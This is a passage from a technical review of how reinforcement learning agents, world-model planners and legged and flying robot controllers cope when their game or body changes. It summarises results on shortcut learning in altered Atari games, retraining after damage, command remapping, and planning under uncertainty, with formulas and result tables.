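The comparison with people concerns the change in score between versions, not skill. Most participants lost heavily at Pong in both versions, and the small improvement is within the margin of error. Participants always played the altered version last and, unlike the agents, could keep learning during those 15 minutes, so some of their gains may come from practice.

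### Following the opponent instead of the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found out why agents fail in Pong. They built SCoBots, agents that choose actions based on named quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network first learns to play, and an algorithm then converts it into a readable decision tree.

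The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works in the original game because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so its height has a correlation above 0.99 with the ball's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

In *shortcut learning*, an agent relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. Suppose the opponent in Pong returns the ball from the top of the screen towards the bottom. In the original game, the opponent's paddle also moves down, so an agent that copies it meets the ball. If the opponent freezes at the top, the agent stays there too and misses.

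When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both SCoBots and agents that saw the screen fell to the level of random play. Maps of the image regions that influenced the screen-based agents had not revealed this problem, since they highlighted both paddles and the ball. Removing the opponent from the SCoBots' input solved the problem. The resulting agents could play with or without a visible opponent, using steep shots that were hard for the opponent to return.

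Training on ordinary Pong would not have corrected the shortcut, because the shortcut earned almost the maximum score. The change did not affect how the ball moved, so a planner with separate rules for the ball and the opponent could still work out where to meet the ball, even before it corrected its rule for the opponent. None of the agents in the HackAtari comparison planned this way.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who can climb to her captive joey or stay below and punch monkeys, which earns more points. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 to 0, while the human average rose from 460 to 2,431. PPO had learned to score by punching monkeys, which was no longer possible. A planner would have switched to rescuing the joey if its model included that reward and it searched far enough ahead.

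### Symbols without a model

The object-based PPO agent received a list of the type, position and size of everything on the screen. This protected it from changes in colour, as the Boxing scores show. But it did worse than the screen-based PPO agent when the Pong opponent froze or the cars stopped.

The list of numbers describes the current situation but doesn't predict what will happen next. The agent still uses a fixed policy to turn these numbers into an action, and it has no rule for how cars move that it could correct or use to search for a plan. In Freeway, for example, an agent that has learned to wait for cars to clear the lane might wait forever for one that doesn't move.

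Symbolic input therefore does not guarantee adaptation. However, some agents without a model coped well. SCoBots lost only 0.2 on the normalised scale, the least of any agent, and their Freeway score rose when the cars stopped. In some games, their scores also had less room to fall. They scored 21 in the original Breakout, compared with 391 for the screen-based PPO agent.

The way an agent receives positions also matters. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced positions on the screen with positions relative to the player. If p is an object's position and p₀ is the player's, the agent receives

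$$\Delta p=p-p_0$$

In Asterix, a cauldron at (1, 5) with the player at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (3, 9) with the player at (3, 4) both have the position (0, 5) relative to the player. The agent can learn one response for both, whereas with screen positions it would have to learn each case separately.

On HackAtari variations of ten games, a transformer trained on screen positions lost 30% of its score, while one trained on relative positions lost only 4%. For a simpler network, using relative positions instead of screen positions reduced the loss from 62% to 7%. Neither kind of network had a model to search.

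This weakens the claim that symbols help only a planner, but the test may have been mild, since a PPO agent that saw only the screen also lost just 7%, far less than in the 2025 study. The average again used only the middle half of the results, so it can hide complete failures in a few games. Relative positions alone would not prevent the Pong shortcut either, because the agent still receives the position of the opponent's paddle.

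### Schema Networks in altered Breakout

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) gave object descriptions to a planner that learned its own rules. They tested it on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

Each rule, or *schema*, lists conditions that must all hold now and one result that follows at the next step. A schema could state, for instance, that a ball touching a brick of a certain colour leads to a reward. Several schemas can predict the same result, and it occurs if any of them applies. The program looks for a small set of schemas that fits its observations by minimising

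$$\frac{1}{D}\,\lvert y-f_W(X)\rvert+C\,\lvert W\rvert$$

X describes the objects in D observations, y records what happened next, and f_W(X) is the prediction of the schemas W. The first term is the share of wrong predictions. The second counts the conditions in the schemas, and C sets the penalty for each. Finding the best set of schemas is NP-hard, so the program adds one schema at a time and accepts only schemas that make no false predictions on the data.

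To plan, it first runs the schemas forward to see which rewards it might reach within a limited number of steps. It takes the earliest reward and works backwards through the schemas to find actions that lead to it. If this fails, it tries the next reward. It then looks for a way to avoid penalties.

The baseline was A3C, a model-free method that trains a policy on several copies of a game in parallel. One version saw only the image, and another also received the object information. None of the agents trained on the altered games:

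| Version of Breakout | A3C, image | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The object information helped A3C in two of the four versions, but A3C remained far behind the planner. This comparison is more direct evidence for the value of a model than the HackAtari results, because both programs received information about the objects. It even favoured A3C in one respect, because A3C's scores average the best two of five training runs, while those for Schema Networks include all five.

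But A3C may have played badly even before the game changed. It had trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth as many as most HackAtari agents, and Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on ordinary Breakout.

Another experiment compared Schema Networks with Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed to reuse earlier skills. Both trained on ordinary Breakout for 100,000 frames and then on the version with a wall for 45,000. Progressive Networks needed much of this extra training to improve. Schema Networks played the version with the wall well from the start and learned no new rules, because the ones they had still applied.

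The experiment's main limitation is that the objects moved to new places but behaved as before, so the planner never had to detect or correct a false rule. The experiment also relied on a vision system that identified every object and its parts without error, and on a game without chance events. The learning method would fail if the same situation led to two different results.

### A model made of small programs

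Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, relaxed the second of these requirements. Their system asks a language model to write hundreds of short programs, each of which predicts one aspect of a game, such as how the player moves on a platform. It combines their predictions by multiplication:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid\text{history})\propto\prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid\text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

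Here o is the next observation, pᵢ is the prediction of program i, and θᵢ is the program's weight. A program that does not mention an object gives all possible outcomes for that object the same probability, so the program does not affect that part of the prediction. The system adjusts the weights to fit its observations and deletes programs with very low weights. A planner then searches the combined model.

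The system began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames from the ordinary game and took at most 3,000 further steps before each test. It received no demonstration of the altered games. One of these was Pong with three balls and three opponents. The other was a new level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must avoid enemies and climb ladders to reach a key:

| Game | PoE-World with planner | PPO, 100,000 steps | PPO, 20 million steps |
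|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −12.3 | −21.0 | 17.0 |
| Altered Pong | −13.7 | −18.7 | 1.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered Montezuma's Revenge | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The planner needed far less experience than PPO, but it still played Pong badly, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the planner reached the key in five of nine attempts on the original level and four of nine on the altered one. The model correctly predicted the whole next observation for only 31% of random frames from the original level. The researchers also had to adapt the object detector by hand for each game.

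As in Breakout, the altered games mostly rearranged familiar objects. The results show that a learned symbolic model can transfer to new layouts with little experience, but the experiments did not test whether it can be repaired after an object starts to behave differently.

The model can also speed up ordinary learning. After training inside it, PPO needed 200,000 real steps to do better than random play, versus a million without that training.

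### Retraining on the altered game

A zero-shot score cannot show how long an agent would take to recover if it resumed training. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, the paper that introduced the collection, provide part of the missing evidence. They trained some PPO agents on original games and others on altered ones, for 10 million frames each:

| Change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, altered game | Agent trained on the altered game |
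|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Frostbite: ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

PPO could learn Pong with a frozen opponent, so the original agent failed because of what it had already learned. But in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the altered version scored nothing. Removing the dangers also removed a source of points, so an agent had to find a distant goal before it received any reward. People could see where to go, and their scores rose in both games.

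The agents in the last column started from scratch, like those in Sutton's fixed maze, so their results do not measure relearning. An agent that already knows the original game could adapt more slowly because of old habits or faster because of useful skills.

One experiment in the same paper did continue training after the game changed. C51, a DQN extension, failed to learn Freeway when it had to choose an action at every frame. Delfosse and colleagues then trained it for seven million steps with the cars stopped, followed by three million with normal traffic. It first learned that crossing the road earned a reward, which made it easier to learn the normal game, where it also had to avoid the cars.

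Retraining can be quick if a fast simulator is available, though someone must first program the new rule into it. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) reimplements more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. On a single processor, PPO can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour from images and in under 17 minutes from object descriptions. When PPO agents were tested without retraining on changed versions of 15 of these games, including simplified ones, they again mostly did worse.

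### Networks that become slower to learn

Relearning can also be slow because of *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things after long training on changing data. Loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting can each occur without the other.

Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated the effect by training a network on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each with two new kinds of object to tell apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. They found a similar decline in PPO when it controlled a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps.

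Continual backpropagation regularly resets a small number of the network's least-used units to random values. This steadily supplies the network with fresh units, and it preserved the network's ability to learn in its developers' tests.

Loss of plasticity cannot explain the HackAtari drops, since the agents were not learning when they were tested on the altered games. It could still slow their recovery if training resumed. To measure this effect, researchers would have to resume training an old Pong agent against the frozen opponent and compare it with a new network trained from random weights. If the old agent learned more slowly, they would also have to separate the effect of its shortcut from any loss of plasticity, for example by resetting some of its units and training it again.

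## Robots with damaged joints or altered controls

A learned controller can adapt to changes in its robot by resuming training. Fabian Domberg and Georg Schildbach, in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, weakened the joints of simulated robots and moved a model car from a simulator to a real track. Agents based on DreamerV3 usually regained stable movement within minutes. Some other systems correct only the link between commands and movements, while others train in advance on so many different robots that they need no further training after a change.

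### Retraining when predictions fail

Domberg and Schildbach use DreamerV3's world model to detect changes as well as to train the policy. While the robot moves, the model predicts the next 15 steps, and the program later compares these predictions with what happened. For a measured quantity x, such as the angle of a joint, the error at time t is

$$e_t=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\lvert\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\rvert$$

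where x̂ is the predicted value. The program averages this error over all measured quantities and calculates a separate error for the reward. If either one moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, training resumes. The reward error alone might react late, while the observation error does not show whether the robot is doing its task worse. The method assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data.

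The replay buffer holds only data collected after the change, since earlier data describes the undamaged robot. The program stops retraining when the rewards, the prediction errors and the networks' training losses have all settled.

| Robot | Change | Experience until movement was stable | Original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking figure | gear ratio of one random joint halved | under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) | until performance levelled off |
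| Simulated four-legged ANYmal | one hind leg keeps a third of its speed | about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) | 25 million steps |
| Model car at 1:10 scale | move from simulation to reality | about 10,000 steps (8 minutes) | 10 million simulated steps |

ANYmal's retraining therefore took about 0.02% as many steps as its original training, and the car's took about 0.1%. The car needed about 40,000 steps, or just over half an hour, to earn as much reward as it had in simulation. At 20 steps per second, its original training would have taken almost six days of real driving. Retraining was probably much shorter because the networks kept their old weights, and much of what the weights encoded about walking or driving still applied.

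One ANYmal run never settled, and the program eventually stopped. The reported averages cover nine runs and appear to exclude this one, so they measure recovery time only for successful runs. The experiments included no planner or model-free learner for comparison, so they don't show how much experience the world model saved.

Once the car had recovered, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on its rear wheels. It began to spin in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The car's turning rate became much harder to predict, but the average observation error hardly changed because it is averaged over many quantities. If one of 20 quantities is off by 1 and the rest are correct, the average error is only 0.05. The car adapted in about 10,000 steps by driving slightly slower. Domberg and Schildbach infer that larger changes take longer to learn, but their evidence from the real car covers only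 two changes.

Retraining can be dangerous even when it takes only minutes. The car hit the walls while it was learning, and a reinforcement learning agent usually has to repeat a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot in a factory might retrain only until it can reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet would have to continue, because nobody could repair it.

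### Retraining only the predictor

An agent that searches its world model before each action has no policy to retrain. LeWorldModel, the neural world model that could not predict the crushing door in the earlier grid-world test, can work this way. It turns each camera image into a list of numbers z and predicts how an action a will change them:

$$\hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t)$$

*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the predictor f after a change. It doesn't change the network that reads images or the one that estimates the reward. Each new step supplies two images and the action between them, which is all the data needed to train f. The planner then uses the updated f for its next search.

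The experiments covered eight changes in four simulated tasks, including delayed commands and altered contact between objects. After 500 episodes, the prediction error of f had fallen by 83% on average. The best score rose from 0.267 to 0.678, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.678 figure is a generous measure because it is the highest result from ten tests during the 500 episodes. The average over the whole period was 0.571. If the score had risen at a steady rate, the average would have been about 0.47, so much of the improvement came early.

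A pretrained PPO policy did worse over the same number of episodes, even though it received the true rewards and the planner did not. This is probably because each step gives f a complete next state to learn from, but gives PPO only a single number, the reward.

*AdaJEPA* (2026) also updates its model and replans after each executed step, but returns to the original model at the start of every episode. It did worse than JEPA-TTT in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the change lasted for all 500 episodes.

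### Correcting the commands

Sometimes the model's predictions about the world are still correct, but the robot's commands now have different effects. In *Library of Hands*, Ahmad, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare this to a joystick mounted a quarter turn off, so that pushing it forward moves the robot left. A moved camera or a new controller can cause the same problem. A planner using LeWorldModel succeeded in 77.5% of episodes with its usual controls and in 7.8% when its commands were rotated by 90 degrees.

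More search does not solve this problem. In a test where the controls kept changing, the planner did slightly worse with four times as many rounds of search, because it still worked out the right movements but sent the wrong commands to carry them out.

Ahmad and colleagues call the link between commands and applied actions the *hand*. They describe it with the formula

$$u_k=M\,c_{k-d}+b$$

where c is the command, u is the action that reaches the robot, d is a delay in steps and b is a constant offset. The matrix M can turn, scale or mirror the command. The program knows c but has no sensor for u, so it runs the predictor backwards to find the action that best explains what the camera saw:

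$$u_t^{*}=\arg\min_a\,\lVert z_{t+1}-f(z_t,a)\rVert^{2}$$

JEPA-TTT reduces the same kind of error by changing f and treating the recorded command as correct. Library of Hands treats f as correct and changes the action. It works in four stages:

1. **Infer the action.** After every five control steps, the program tries nine starting guesses and improves each one by gradient descent. It ignores the result if no action explains the images well. It also gives less weight to steps where the action had little visible effect, for example because the agent was pushing against a wall.
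2. **Fit a map.** It considers five kinds of map: no change, a turn with scaling, a mirror image, any linear map, and a linear map with an offset. It combines each with six possible delays and selects the most probable of the 30 models.
3. **Store the map.** If the same controls return later, the program only has to recognise them.
4. **Plan through the map.** The planner passes each candidate command through the map before f predicts the result.

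If a command to move right moves the robot up, its controls may have been rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise or mirrored so that the two axes are swapped. A command to move up would distinguish these cases, because the rotation would send the robot left and the mirroring would send it right. If the robot goes left, the planner can work out that it has to command "down" to move right. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, states more generally that a longer history helps only if it contains a measurement that separates the possible causes.

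The main test used long series of episodes in which the controls changed and often changed back. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes:

| Task | Uncorrected planner | Library of Hands | Planner told the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into position | 20.6 | 64.7 | 83.0 |
| Move a two-jointed arm | 28.6 | 65.4 | 81.7 |
| Find the door between two rooms | 36.6 | 56.9 | 67.8 |
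| All three | 28.6 | 62.3 | 77.5 |

When the controls never changed, the method lost only 0.6 percentage points, because of occasional false alarms. It also used about a fifth less computing time per step than the uncorrected planner, because its predictions failed less often and it searched less.

Memory accounted for part of the improvement. In one series, the method succeeded in 59.2% of episodes when a map first appeared and in 70.5% when a known map returned. Most of the remaining loss came from the start of the first episode after a switch, when the program still planned with the previous map because it had no evidence of the new one.

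### When the world changes too

Library of Hands assumes that f, its model of how the body moves, remains accurate after the change and that a transformation of the commands, M, can describe the main error. A weak motor can fit these assumptions. In the arm task, the two commands are the joint torques, so a motor at half strength would halve one number in M. A missing limb would change how the body moves, so f would be wrong.

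Ahmad and colleagues tested the method with the assumption violated, by changing the block's friction or centre of gravity. The method then did 5 percentage points worse because it sometimes attributed the new movements to a change in the controls. HYDRA, which searches over physical parameters, could make a similar mistake if it can account for air resistance only by lowering the push force in its model.

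Library of Hands shows the same trade-off when compared with JEPA-TTT. On JEPA-TTT's own tests, Library of Hands reached a best success rate 14.3 points higher when the commands were rotated by a fixed angle. It did worse in the two-room task, where the angle depended on the robot's position, so no single map could describe it. When earlier controls kept returning, Library of Hands led by 33.8 points in the episodes just after each return. JEPA-TTT had to retrain after each switch because its weights still fitted the previous controls.

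Ahmad and colleagues tried the method with three models pretrained on data from real robots, each controlling an arm in a simulated kitchen. It met their criteria for success with two of the models. They did not test it on a physical robot.

### Training for many bodies in advance

A legged robot may not have time to retrain. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue in *RMA* that a robot without a suitable gait may fall and break while collecting even three to five minutes of data. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, does all its training in a simulator.

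The simulator varies the robot's payload, the strength of its motors, the friction of the ground and other conditions. A network compresses 17 numbers describing these conditions into a list z of eight, and reinforcement learning trains a walking policy that receives z as an input. A real robot cannot measure most of the 17 numbers, so a second network φ learns to estimate z from the states x and actions a of the last half second, which is 50 steps:

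$$\hat z_t=\varphi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This is possible because the same command moves a joint differently under a heavy load or on a slippery floor. The weights stay fixed after training. When the robot steps onto oil, only its estimate of z changes. The robot updates this estimate ten times per second, and the policy responds to it.

The policy does not need an exact estimate of what has changed, because different causes, such as a heavier cart and a weaker push, can call for the same action. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) therefore estimates z, a compact encoding of the physical conditions. In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with RMA, compared with 56.5% when a network estimated the physical conditions directly and 52.1% when the policy received no estimates. It succeeded in 76.2% when the policy received the true z instead of an estimate.

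Training a robot in advance for many conditions requires far more experience than retraining it after one change. RMA's networks trained on about 1.28 billion simulated time steps, equivalent to almost five months of continuous walking. But the simulation took only 27 hours on an ordinary desktop computer, and the robot could then adapt to many conditions in less than a second.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended the idea from physical conditions to rules in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a three-dimensional world where certain pairs of objects disappear when they come close to each other, and new objects may replace them. Some of these rules are hidden from AdA. It attempts each task several times and remembers earlier tries, so it can test combinations of objects and then use what it learns.

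AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. On 1,000 new tasks of the same general kind, extra attempts improved its score in more than 80% of cases, without any change to its weights. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

### Milliseconds or seconds of evidence

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same approach to a much wider range of robots. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, a helicopter with four propellers. They then trained a single network with only 2,084 weights to imitate all of them. The network receives no information about which quadrotor it is flying, but adapts to the aircraft's responses within milliseconds. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms.

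The network had also formed an estimate of the robot's thrust-to-weight ratio, although nobody had trained it to predict this. A linear formula applied to the network's internal state explained about 95% of the variation in the ratio. A policy can therefore identify part of a robot's physics without a model that it could search.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a policy to cope with motor failures. During training in simulation, a random joint lost some or all of its power at a random moment. The policy then kept a real 68-kilogram, four-legged robot walking on flat ground after a rear knee suddenly lost power. The policy used only three recent observations, taken at 50 per second, and adding a single past observation to the current one gave most of the benefit. This short history was probably enough because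 only one of the 12 joints could fail at a time.

A policy that has to cope with more kinds of damage needs a longer history. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels. With six layers, its network can use about 18 seconds of experience, including earlier falls.

When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward at first but was walking on the other three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began to walk with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations.

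In simulated tests on ten commercial and research robots that were not in its training set, LocoFormer covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal, or 98% after five seconds of practice. A policy trained specifically for each robot covered 99%. Another policy, which received a description of each robot's body but retained much less of its movement history, covered 78%. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

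### Outside the trained range

Kumar and colleagues recommend that training should include the full range of conditions a robot will meet. *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of damaged legged robots with arms, similarly notes that training on a fixed set of faults does not fully prepare a robot for others. But performance does not always collapse at the edge of the trained range:

| System | Training | Test outside the range | Result |
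|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | payloads up to 6 kg | 12 kg, the robot's own weight | high success rate |
| RAPTOR | matching propellers | a mixture of two- and three-bladed ones | stable flight |
| RAPTOR | thrust up to 5 times weight | 12 times weight, in simulation | stable flight, but large errors in height |
| LocoFormer | complete legs | lower legs cut off | walks after 7–8 seconds |
| LocoFormer | a set range of physical conditions | twice that range, in simulation | stays upright longer after more practice |
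| AdA | hardly any tool use | one object must serve as a tool to move another | fails, although people succeed |

RAPTOR's height errors came from the limited range of thrust-to-weight ratios used in training. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the same quadrotor's thrust to five times its weight, it followed its course very accurately. They suggest that training on a wider range would help.

A wider range can also make a robot worse at its ordinary work, because the policy learns to move cautiously enough for the worst case. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the medium and 0.27 with the wide. A policy that can detect its current conditions can move cautiously only when they require it.

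A robot can also combine preparation with retraining. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies like RMA's struggle with severe disturbances because they react to recent history without predicting what will happen next. RMA's success with a 12-kilogram load is a counterexample. Dai and colleagues first train a policy and a neural model of the robot's movements on varied conditions in a simulator. If the real conditions differ too much from the simulated ones, they record a batch of data on the robot and use it to correct the model. They then continue training the policy with PPO inside the corrected model, which requires no further experience on the real robot.

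The data come from running several versions of the old policy, including unfinished ones and ones with added noise. Data from a single policy would cover only the few situations it visits, and the model would make plausible but wrong predictions about the rest. With this method, a real two-legged robot adapted to a load of 80% of its weight and to an oiled floor. The method works only if the old policies can still control the changed robot well enough to record the data safely.

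## When the planner has no action that works

Replanning after a failure works only if some plan still leads to the goal. In some environments, one unlucky step makes the goal unreachable, so a planner has to weigh the risk before it acts. In others, the goal is still reachable, but only through an action missing from the planner's model. For example, a robot may need a part from inside a drawer when its model has no action for opening drawers.

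### A planner that ignores chance

The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, held in 2004, set problems in which actions had several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Most entries treated the problems as Markov decision processes. The winner, FF-Replan, threw the probabilities away. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

1. Rewrite the model so that every action has a certain outcome.
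2. Find a plan with FF, a fast planner for problems without chance events.
3. Follow the plan until the world is in a state that the plan did not predict.
4. Plan again from that state.

The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned each possible outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose which one occurred. This is optimistic in much the same way as assuming that unknown ground is free of obstacles, but a robot that finds a corridor blocked can usually turn back, while an agent may be unable to undo a bad outcome.

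On the 2006 competition's problems, the later version succeeded in 77% of trials, averaged over nine kinds of problem, compared with 54% for the official winner.

### Stuck on a roof

Thiébaux and Little (2008), in *Climber*, give a small problem on which this approach fails. A person is on a roof, the ladder has fallen, and the goal is to reach the ground alive. Someone on the ground will certainly put the ladder back if asked. The person can also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

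FF-Replan compares a plan of one action with a plan of two:

| How the planner compares plans | Climb down now | Call for help, then use the ladder | Choice | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcomes, fewest actions | 1 | 2 | climb | 60% |
| Any outcome, fewest actions | 1 | 2 | climb | 60% |
| Any outcome, lowest total of −ln p | 0.51 | 0 | call | 100% |
| Highest expected reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | call | 100% |

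After a fall, FF-Replan notices the surprise and searches again, but every action requires the person to be alive, so it finds no plan.

In the third row, each outcome has a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one whose whole sequence of outcomes is most likely. This solves the roof problem but not every problem of this kind. Suppose action A can lead to the goal in two ways, each with a probability of 0.45, and is fatal otherwise. Action B can lead there in one way, with a probability of 0.6. The planner chooses B because its single path has a penalty of 0.51, compared with 0.80 for either path of A, even though A succeeds 90% of the time.

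The fourth row adds up all the outcomes, as the Bellman equation does. A Q-learner would arrive at the same two values, but only after falling off the roof repeatedly. It would therefore need a simulator with the right probabilities, which a planner could use directly. FF-Replan fails here because it discards information, so the roof problem is not an argument against planning in general. But considering every outcome takes much more computation, which is why FF-Replan's shortcut was attractive.

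### When the shortcut is safe

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) worked out when a planner does worse by ignoring probabilities. A 2018 blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions. The problem must have more than one way to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. It must also have a dead end that one choice makes more likely than another, although both choices could still lead to the goal. A planner that only risks dropping a block on the table faces no dead end, because it can pick the block up and continue.

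Two problems from the 2004 competition come close to a controlled test. In both, a driver may get a flat tyre, and only one of the two routes has spare tyres along it. In one version the driver can also call a breakdown service, so no flat tyre is final. The table shows successes in 30 trials:

| Problem | Dead ends | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, every outcome | Best other planner |
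|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres, with breakdown service | no | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tyres, without it | yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Journeys whose steps rarely take effect | no | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The last problem has no dead ends, but the winning version still failed every trial. Each step of the journey has only a small chance of taking effect, so the agent has to keep trying. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome models each step as never working, so it finds no plan.

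FF-Replan succeeded in 95% of trials on the 2006 problems without dead ends and 62% of trials on those with them. It still beat the official winner in four of the five groups with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues attribute this partly to problems that were easier than they looked. For example, many of the tyre problems did not require a careful choice of route.

They also suggest ways to restore some of the missing information without solving the full decision process. In *hindsight optimisation*, the program draws a random future in which the outcome of every action is fixed, finds the best plan for that future, and repeats this many times. It could then choose the action that most often comes first in these plans. On the roof, this would still wrongly pick climbing, because climbing is the shortest plan in 60% of the futures. Averaging each action's results across the futures would correctly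 pick calling for help, because it can succeed in every future. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) report in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* that a planner based on this idea beat FF-Replan on many problems.

### Learning the step that fails

Better use of probabilities doesn't help if the model lacks the necessary action. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) let a planner use reinforcement learning to learn the missing part. They tested it in a Minecraft-like grid of 12 by 12 cells, where an agent gathers wood and rubber to craft a pogo stick.

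Suppose that trees suddenly break only if the agent holds an axe, and an axe has appeared somewhere in the grid. The planner's model contains no operator for taking or using an axe. RAPid-Learn proceeds as follows:

1. **Plan as before.** The planner makes its usual plan, which includes breaking a tree. The plan still looks valid because the model doesn't mention the axe.
2. **Notice the failure.** After the agent hits the tree, the model predicts a log in the inventory, but there isn't one. Planning again would give the same plan.
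3. **Set up a small learning problem.** It starts where the plan stopped. The learner can use basic movements, any new actions, and existing operators such as "approach the tree".
4. **Define success.** The learner succeeds if it achieves the effect of the failed operator, or that of a later operator that depended on it, and the planner can find a plan from there to the final goal.
5. **Train a policy.** Each episode repeats the plan up to the failed step, so the learner practises only what the planner cannot do.
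6. **Store the policy.** Whenever the same operator fails again, the agent runs the policy and then returns to the plan.

The reward for each step is

$$r=\begin{cases}1000 & \text{if the learner succeeds}\\ -350 & \text{if it achieves the effect but no plan to the goal remains}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty of 350 is for dead ends. For example, an agent that turns too much of its wood into sticks can no longer craft a pogo stick, even if it has learned to use the axe.

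The learner may skip part of the old plan, because achieving the effect of a later operator also counts. In one test, trees stopped yielding logs, but a new action scraped planks directly from the trees. The old plan used logs only to make planks, so a learner that obtained planks could hand control back to the planner without getting a log.

The new policy is attached to the old operator and runs when that operator fails. It doesn't give the planner a new operator, so the planner's model still doesn't include the fact that breaking a tree requires an axe. Goel and colleagues leave converting such policies into symbolic operators to future work.

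### Fewer steps, with a head start

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two agents that had learned the whole task before the change and then continued training. One transferred its policy and value function, and the other only its policy. The table gives the average number of steps until each agent had adapted, with its success rate afterwards in brackets:

| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided exploration | RAPid-Learn, plain exploration | Policy and value transfer | Policy transfer |
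|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe needed, lying in the grid | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| Crafting table on fire, water in the grid | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| Axe and fire, with both remedies in the inventory | 4,020 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
| Trees yield planks instead of logs | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |
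| Rubber only from a tap placed at a new kind of tree | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | did not adapt | did not adapt |

The guided version sometimes sent the agent to a new object first, and it favoured new actions and the operator that had failed. It needed 10 to 44 times fewer steps than the faster transfer agent in the four tests that both completed. But plain exploration was quicker than guided exploration in three of the five tests, so most of the reduction must come from the smaller learning problem.

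RAPid-Learn started with a complete hand-written PDDL description of the original task, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this strongly favours it. The "approach" actions also relied on a built-in A* search to find the route. Without these actions, the version with plain exploration never learned to put out the fire when it first had to fetch the water.

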